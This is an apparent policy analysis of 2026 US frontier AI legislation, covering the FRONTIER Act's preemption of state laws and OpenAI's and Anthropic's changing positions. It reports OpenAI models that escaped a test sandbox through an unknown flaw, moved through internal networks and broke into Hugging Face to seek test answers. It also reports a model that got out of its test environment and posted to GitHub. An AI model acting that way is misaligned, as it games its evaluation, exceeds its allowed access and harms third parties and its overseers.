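Ordinary violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. A 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. State attorneys general who opted into the scheme could also sue, but their cases would pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

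The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get notice in most cases, a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and court review. After the export-control threats of 2026, a predictable process would benefit even a company with no interest in preempting state laws.

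### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks, including safety frameworks and test results;
- outside audits, evaluations and certification related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

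These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The bill does not define "new", which could mean duties that go beyond federal law or duties that states adopt later. But it bars states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, and its sponsors describe it as a uniform national standard, so it would probably override existing state duties too.

The clause is narrower than the June draft's, which covered all regulation of model development. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California could still bring its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because the suit relies on general laws. A state might even be able to bar the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, because such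 a rule is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Courts could disagree, because the bill's protection for state rules on AI use does not cover developers' duties when releasing a model.

In other respects the bill favours developers more than the draft did. It drops the draft's three-year limit and has no expiry date. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year provision in December, but the limit appears in the June draft, not in the bill as introduced.

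The preemption clause also covers more entities than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but the clause protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. A developer that used half that much computing power would have no duties under the bill, and no state could require it to disclose or audit its catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap could widen as training becomes more efficient and smaller models become more dangerous.

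The bill could also end state duties before the federal ones begin. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would presumably take effect on enactment. Large developers, however, would have at least a year before their first framework and audit were due, and the six-monthly assessments would not begin until a year after Commerce had licensed an assessor with capacity to take on work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies audits of AI companies, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

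In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors justified preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That argument is weakest for frontier safety, where the rules are least fragmented. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but many of those concern matters that the bill leaves to the states, such as consumer protection. A developer that reported incidents within 72 hours and hired a yearly auditor would meet the strictest of the main duties in all three states' frontier laws. The sponsors' argument becomes stronger if states' rules diverge. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November California proposed its own safety and security standards, continuing oversight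 of developers and emergency powers.

### Who supported the bill

Five days after Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, her office published praise for it from nine organizations in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The nine included policy institutes and safety advocates but no frontier developer or large technology trade group. OpenAI backed the bill's audits and published a blueprint for federal law. Anthropic wrote its own draft, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the backlash when it leaked that October. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing.

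Several safety groups supported the bill's duties but opposed its override of state law. ARI acknowledged in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was an improvement. On 16 September it joined 19 other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026) that set out minimum terms for any federal law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could add to.

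The signers included Encode, which had called the FRONTIER Act "very much a step in the right direction" in July, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose support Trahan announced in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Both groups wanted the bill to advance but wanted its preemption clause changed. Since a supporter can endorse a bill that limits what states may require and still prefer one that sets only a federal minimum, a company's support for the bill doesn't show that it wants the limit. Nor does a company's praise for the audits show that it would still want them if states could demand more.

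### Voluntary commitments while the bill waited

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Meanwhile, developers made new voluntary promises.

On 12 September Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The civil-society letter followed four days later. Its signers called the recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

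On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The outside auditor resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act. But under the bill, auditors could have no financial interest in the developer, developers would publish redacted audit reports, and the government could sue a company that refused to take part. The accord has no such enforcement.

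The accord's timing fits the forestalling hypothesis, since a binding bill with audits was pending and a hearing seemed close. But the accord also suited a president who opposed new regulation, so the companies may have been accommodating the White House as much as trying to stop Congress. If they hoped it would reduce demand for legislation, it had little visible effect on Trahan, who proposed a stronger bill less than two months later.

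### Trahan's outline and the change from ceiling to floor

Democrats won majorities in the November midterm elections, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and leave more protective ones in place.

Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

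| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it overrides | Laws specifically regulating model development | Developer duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Laws less protective than the federal one |
| Stricter state rules | Blocked | Blocked in those three areas | Allowed |
| Duration of the override | Three years | No expiry | Unknown until the text appears |
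| Outside review | Audits twice a year | Yearly audits; assessments every six months for the largest developers | Adds audits related to recursive self-improvement |

The outline makes it possible to separate two motives that the earlier bills combined, lowering compliance costs and benefiting the public. Suppose a developer expects to spend 40 on complying with state laws over the next few years if Congress does nothing, and 20 on complying with the federal duties if they become law. Under a ceiling it pays only the 20, so it gains even if it has no interest in safety. Under a floor it also pays to meet stricter state requirements. If those cost another 25, the total is 45, and a developer that cared only about cost would prefer no federal law. A developer that also valued the public benefit of the federal duties at 10 would support both versions, because its net cost under a floor would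 be 35, less than the 40 it would spend without a federal law.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on what the states would do. If stricter state rules added only 15, the total under a floor would be 35, and the purely self-interested developer would support the floor too. The comparison works only for companies that expect states to go well beyond federal law. Companies can reasonably expect that after the election, in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and after California's proposals, which came the day before Trahan published her outline.

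A company that opposed a floor would not necessarily be forestalling, since it might only dislike following 50 sets of rules. It could show this by accepting a strict ceiling, with federal rules as demanding as the strongest state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, came close to offering that compromise at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way. A company that rejected both a floor and a strict ceiling would have a hard time attributing its position to a dislike of varying state rules.

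Support for a floor is weaker evidence because the bill may have little chance of becoming law. Butler and Fiefia both doubted that Congress would enact comprehensive AI legislation within a year. Democrats lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and the White House favours a light federal ceiling. A company could praise the floor to gain some goodwill, expecting Trump to block it and never having to comply. Its lobbying on the text would be better evidence than its press releases, especially its lobbying on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A state law that sets a shorter deadline for reporting the same incidents would be easy to judge, but one that sets a shorter deadline for fewer incidents would be harder. A company could weaken a floor considerably by securing a narrow definition of "more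 protective".

News coverage up to early December 2026 contained no statement on the outline from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, though any of them may have responded on its own site or in private. Their silence is not surprising, since there was no bill text to study. The closest thing to an industry response came from Matt Schruers, president of CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said at the 1 December panel, adding that the aim was a harmonized national approach. He argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a weak objection to this bill, because its costliest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

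A dispute in Massachusetts gave an earlier indication of where some developers might stand. A state Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, compared with every six under the FRONTIER Act. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over the proposal. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block the Massachusetts rule, while Trahan's floor would probably let it stand.

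## OpenAI's changing position, August 2025 to September 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept voluntary agreements in place of state AI safety rules. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory rules. Its position had begun to change before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI asked for | What it wanted from the states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | Credit for EU and federal commitments | An exemption for developers that had made them |
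| 2 June 2026 | Federal evaluations, audits and incident reports | No rules of their own on the same risks, once a federal law was in place |
| 15 July 2026 | Matching state laws, then a federal one | Nothing much beyond a shared core |
| 21 August 2026 | Changes to SB 53 | New duties covering models in training and testing |
| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | Stricter rules until Congress acts |
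| 15 September 2026 | The audits in the FRONTIER Act | No position reported |

### The letter to Governor Newsom

A month after Senator Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code of practice or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, because it already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced a week before the letter that it would sign the code.

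The EU route was much more demanding than the CAISI route. Signatories to the EU code take on detailed duties, including the use of outside evaluators in most cases, whereas companies can leave a CAISI agreement at any time. OpenAI's proposal would have let a developer meet California's legal requirements through a testing agreement that it was free to end. Few statements by a frontier developer come closer to the original forestalling hypothesis, in which developers offer voluntary testing as a substitute for binding law.

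Lehane argued that states cannot carry out tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is largely true, but SB 53 did not require California to test anything. It required companies to publish their plans and report incidents to the state, and a testing agreement with a federal office does not make them do either. Lehane also warned that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit while American companies struggled with inconsistent rules. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later without granting the general exemption.

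In a post the day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to spare small developers the burdens meant for larger ones. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote, in a sentence critics returned to a year later.

### The federal blueprint

Ten months later, OpenAI proposed a federal law of its own. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and security for model weights. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. OpenAI made this proposal six days after the Illinois legislature approved a similar audit requirement, but before Governor Pritzker signed it and before OpenAI praised the Illinois law in July.

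OpenAI also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. About two months earlier it had testified for the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from most lawsuits over AI disasters.

The most ambitious proposal was for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Evaluators would measure a model's capabilities, check its safeguards and recommend improvements, but they could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

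In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argued that a "mandatory" evaluation of this kind is closer to an advisory one. She compared it to a well-funded government testing team whose results the company must disclose. Disclosure and later lawsuits may discipline a company in most cases, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

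Khan's objection to the deadline is harder to answer. Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days and its staff could complete two evaluations in that time. If five developers submitted models in the same month, three could release theirs before CAISI had finished evaluating them, and the number would grow with each additional submission. Khan suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would keep some pressure on the agency without rewarding companies for its delays.

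Even so, the blueprint went further than the three state frontier laws, none of which requires a government agency to test a model. A developer that released a model against CAISI's published advice would also have to explain its decision to customers and, if something went wrong, to a court. OpenAI was already submitting models to CAISI, so the main changes for the company would be that testing became mandatory and CAISI's advice was published.

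In return, OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". The blueprint calls for this only after a comprehensive federal framework is in place, so state duties should last until their replacements work. Khan feared that Congress would override state law first, because that takes one clause, while evaluation methods and qualified assessors take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, had this weakness.

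She also asked why private assessors should do so much of the work. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could assess them itself instead of relying on assessors the companies pay. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measurement methods together with developers, and Khan thought this gave companies more lasting influence than the statute would. A company could accept a strict law and later soften it by helping to decide which test scores count as dangerous.

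In the blueprint, OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", a restriction that soon became important. It would leave out most of what goes wrong while a developer is still testing a model.

### Reverse federalism and its limits

In the July post on reverse federalism, Lehane named safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the elements states should share. He acknowledged that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, and his warning about "policy creep" referred to these additions.

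OpenAI's second warning was against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security risks or technical reviews. States that heeded both warnings could not adopt most testing mandates, and probably could not adopt a limit like New York's original bar on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI was asking states to limit their own rules voluntarily while Congress considered whether to make them do so.

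Lehane published the post on 15 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the next day that an intruder had broken into its systems, and OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own models.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the August request

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. It kept them in a sandbox whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers.

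SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Wiener told the site that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed that bill, which would also have required annual outside audits.

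On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's LinkedIn post, which asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. The post also asked that developers be required to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development so that the model could not get around internal controls.

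The request reversed the June blueprint's limit to deployed models, the clearest substantive change in the series. It was still narrow, because OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped its sandbox and reached the internet without breaking into anyone's systems might not count. KQED described such a case, in which a model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that case a day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack.

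Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, welcomed the request. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, he said that the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped. He found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". The Next Web reported that OpenAI backed the law only after Newsom signed it, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had lobbied against the bill.

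The request also came in the last days of California's legislative session, so the changes might not pass that year. Like Anthropic's list of improvements to SB 53 a year earlier, it put a stronger position on record when legislators could hardly act on it.

### The September endorsements

On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. His advice to the states had changed since July. He now wrote that they should "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

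He also endorsed four California bills. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, without saying which, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

| Bill | What it does | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Lets the state designate expert organizations to assess AI risks | Organizations that seek the designation |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence | Auditors |
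| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening under federal standards for gene synthesis | Gene-synthesis providers and equipment makers |

Only SB 1119 seems likely to place substantial duties on OpenAI itself, and it concerns children's safety, not catastrophic risk.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for these organizations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its fee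 cannot depend on the result.

The law does not require developers to hire these organizations. Its sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have some reason to commission an audit, but it does not give them the immunity that the Illinois liability shield would have granted.

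The bill had been stronger two months earlier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis dated 1 July, describes a seven-member state commission that could write two sets of standards. One would have covered compliance with state law, and the other would have recognized systems that went well beyond it. Legislators later removed the commission and its standards. Several technology trade groups opposed the July version. The Senate had first passed the bill 31 to 7, and it approved the final text 37 to 0. The changes may have won over some opponents, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which came between the July analysis and the final vote.

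Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors cannot seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can remove violators from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version drops that ban, so auditors can apply for a job with a company as soon as they finish auditing it.

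The register will open a year after the first Illinois audits fall due. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so AB 1405 sets rules for a service that California does not yet require frontier developers to buy. Those rules could still make a later audit mandate easier to pass, because legislators would not also have to create an auditing profession.

### What the timing is worth

The legislature finished with SB 813 on 30 August, ten days before OpenAI endorsed it. Newsom signed it and AB 1405 on the day of the endorsement. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* dates the signings a day earlier, but the enacted text and CIO Dive both give 9 September.

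An endorsement at that stage can influence only the governor. Suppose OpenAI's support raised the chance that Newsom would sign SB 813 from 95% to 97%. The law requires nothing of OpenAI. In that case a sincere supporter would endorse it, and so would a forestaller or a company that wanted credit for backing a successful bill. The endorsement is therefore very weak evidence of which one OpenAI was.

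The other two bills were still awaiting Newsom's decision. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 may have mattered more, because that bill would cost chatbot companies money and Newsom might have worried about their opposition. Lehane wrote that the company had signalled its support for SB 1119 shortly before the September post.

Support for a pending bill is better evidence. On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was still in committee, so industry support could affect its progress. CBS News called this the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment, but the June blueprint had already asked for one in general terms. In September OpenAI supported audits in a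 specific bill for the first time.

But the bill also contained the override of state law that OpenAI had requested in June, so a company could support it either because it wanted audits or because it accepted them in exchange for the override.

### Danger, pressure and reputation

Lehane's explanation was that the company had seen new evidence of danger. The August request fits this explanation, since OpenAI asked for monitoring during testing soon after its models had escaped from a test. According to The Next Web, Lehane also told the *Guardian* in August that a national law should include a way to pause development, whereas the June blueprint had denied evaluators any power to stop a release.

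New evidence cannot explain the whole change, however. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already moved from seeking an exemption to proposing mandatory evaluations and audits. It also had an earlier warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, before it published a blueprint that covered only incidents with deployed models. Some people at the company may not have known about the activity or understood it until later.

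The June shift came as Congress was becoming more active. Khan noted that the blueprint appeared in the same week as a White House executive order on advanced AI, Sam Altman's meetings with congressional leaders and the draft Great American AI Act. The pressure was much greater by September, when California's Attorney General was investigating the attack, members of Congress were demanding records, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

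As in the worked example at the start, a rising chance of strict law makes a milder one more attractive to a self-interested company. Lehane told the *Guardian* that he expected a national law early in 2027, under a new Congress, but urged the existing Congress to act first. A company trying to forestall stricter law would have preferred the existing Congress, whose leading bill included a ceiling. But Lehane's stated reason was that waiting too long was the greater risk, and nobody in September could be sure what the next Congress would want. He also encouraged states to go further in the meantime, which would make little sense if his only aim was to stop them.

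OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that the August request could help it show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously after its models had hacked another company. According to The Next Web, a Business Insider reporter said more bluntly that asking for rules let OpenAI advertise that its unreleased models were alarmingly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

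OpenAI's conduct when disclosure could hurt it is more informative than its public statements. It revealed its role in the attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and it gave the evaluators METR and Redwood Research access to investigate. According to Mission Local, however, the investigators agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate. OpenAI's September proposals have a similar limit. They would require companies to give prompt written notice to organizations their models had broken into, but OpenAI was still working out which other incidents should be reported to the federal government.

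### Costs for rivals

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI wanted rules its competitors would find harder to meet. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told *Fortune* that the August request could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. Monitoring models throughout development requires staff, technology, internal policies and committees, and newer companies would have to pay for them while trying to catch up. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". He also cited the company's 2025 remark that large firms can absorb such costs.

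The Next Web made the same argument about the September proposals, writing that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on the list. If so, the law would cost OpenAI little but force others to build new departments.

OpenAI answers that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. SB 53 already partly does this, because its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kimura's warning assumed that the new duties would eventually apply to more companies. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would have no duties under SB 53, with or without the changes OpenAI wanted.

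The threshold does not remove the problem for everyone. SB 53 requires all developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue, to report critical incidents. OpenAI's request refers to frontier models and does not limit the monitoring duty to large developers. Few small companies could afford to train such a model, but one that did might have to monitor it as closely as OpenAI monitors its own.

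Companies just above the revenue line would face the highest costs relative to their revenue. If a monitoring programme cost $20 million a year regardless of company size, it would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.1% at one earning $20 billion. Khan described the audit and evaluation duties in the June blueprint as a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier tier, and noted that OpenAI had not said where the threshold would be or who would pay. Any moat would protect the largest developers from the next few companies down, not from start-ups.

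A company could also make the same request because it wants a level playing field, a reason Anthropic gave when it endorsed SB 53. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be both necessary and useful to OpenAI, saying that "both of those statements can exist at the same time". Either way, a company that wants to burden its rivals has reason to support strict rules, so this motive would not by itself lead OpenAI to seek weak ones. It also poorly explains the June blueprint, which would let a rival release a model that had failed its federal evaluation.

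## Anthropic's June 2026 framework and October 2026 draft bill

OpenAI made its requests in public, where they could also improve its reputation. Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026, then privately circulated a draft bill among a few congressional offices until Politico obtained a copy that October. The draft is probably the better guide to what Anthropic would accept as law, because the company did not write it for public praise.

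### What the framework asked for

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law that mostly required disclosure. By 10 June 2026, when it published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it considered transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and wanted governments to have the legal power to block dangerous models.

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the details. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The computing threshold matches the EU's, and a developer that meets it could be covered because of its research spending, even with little revenue. The duties concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three risks worse. SB 53 covers a wider range of weapons, including chemical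 and nuclear ones.

Developers would publish a safety framework, certify every year that they had followed it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Every six months they would also publish a risk report on the models they offer to customers and on any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Readers of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything.

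Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a company has complied with the rules. Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose whoever will ask the least of them. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that it explore licensing and pooled funding.

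Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, unlike SB 53's fixed cap.

Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to do so and offered legislators a set of options. In one of them, a government agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
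- the evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently independent;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on the market. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies in court and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Both limits predate the October draft, so including them there was not a retreat.

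### The condition for overriding state law

Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it enacted a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, the override should cover only functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Ambiguities should be resolved in the states' favour, and following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

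The condition is hard to apply to the power to block models, because Anthropic offered several versions of that power and said policymakers could begin with a lighter one. Read literally, the condition requires the strongest version. The summary's requirement is a law "at least as strong as the framework", and a company could more easily claim that a mild version meets it.

Even read literally, Anthropic's condition would not protect every state rule. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the framework gives them 15 days. A federal law could therefore satisfy the condition and still lengthen the reporting deadline in those states.

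### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its proposals, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone.

According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed that it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risk. The *Wall Street Journal* traced the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's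 draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

The Institute for Law & AI described the episode as the abrupt creation of a de facto licensing regime and argued that it made federal legislation urgent. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration, which had banned the company from the Pentagon that February. Any federal power to block models would go to the same government, so Anthropic had a practical reason to care about how the law limited that power.

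### The October draft

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been pitching a confidential bill to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it "represents the proposals" in the June framework. The law firm Baker Botts took the same view in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill keeps many of the framework's duties, including published safety frameworks, reports on new models, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Its clauses on enforcement and state law differ more from the framework.

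| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; government to set standards and explore licensing and pooled funding | Register with Commerce and certify themselves; laboratories may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| An evaluator finds serious danger | The agency can seek remedies on the basis of that finding | The evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours if the risk is imminent; Commerce must then make its own case |
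| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that amplifies them | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls |
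| Who can block | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Other federal agencies | No provision | May not suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered in risk reports; the blocking options concern deployment | A court can halt their use |
| A model breaks out of a test environment | Reportable if it causes death or injury, or if deception of the developer shows increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if the model gains access to outside systems |
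| New rules by the agency | Possible, with safeguards against abuse | Almost none |
| State law | Override only under a strong federal regime, and narrowly | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; states may not suspend models |

The draft is stronger than the framework on internal use and on escapes from testing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a reply to critics that the company had made both changes after that summer's incidents. He also said the draft would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not. His reply appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credited the draft with good provisions on company security.

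### How hard it would be to block a model

Cimino defended the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion by saying that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law. The numbers do match, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and write about, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold in the draft can therefore leave a dangerous model on the market, rather than just reducing what companies publish.

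The word "imminent" probably matters more than the numbers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helps amateurs with pathogens so much that there is a 5% chance of an attack killing more than 50 people within a year. Under the June option, the evaluator could call that a significant risk, and the agency could act against the developer based on that finding. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, even though nobody knew of a planned attack. The risks that Anthropic worries about most are often like this, because a model can make a catastrophe easier long before anyone attempts one.

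Critics also objected to how much Commerce would have to prove. Hashim reported that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin, whose comments Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, added that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

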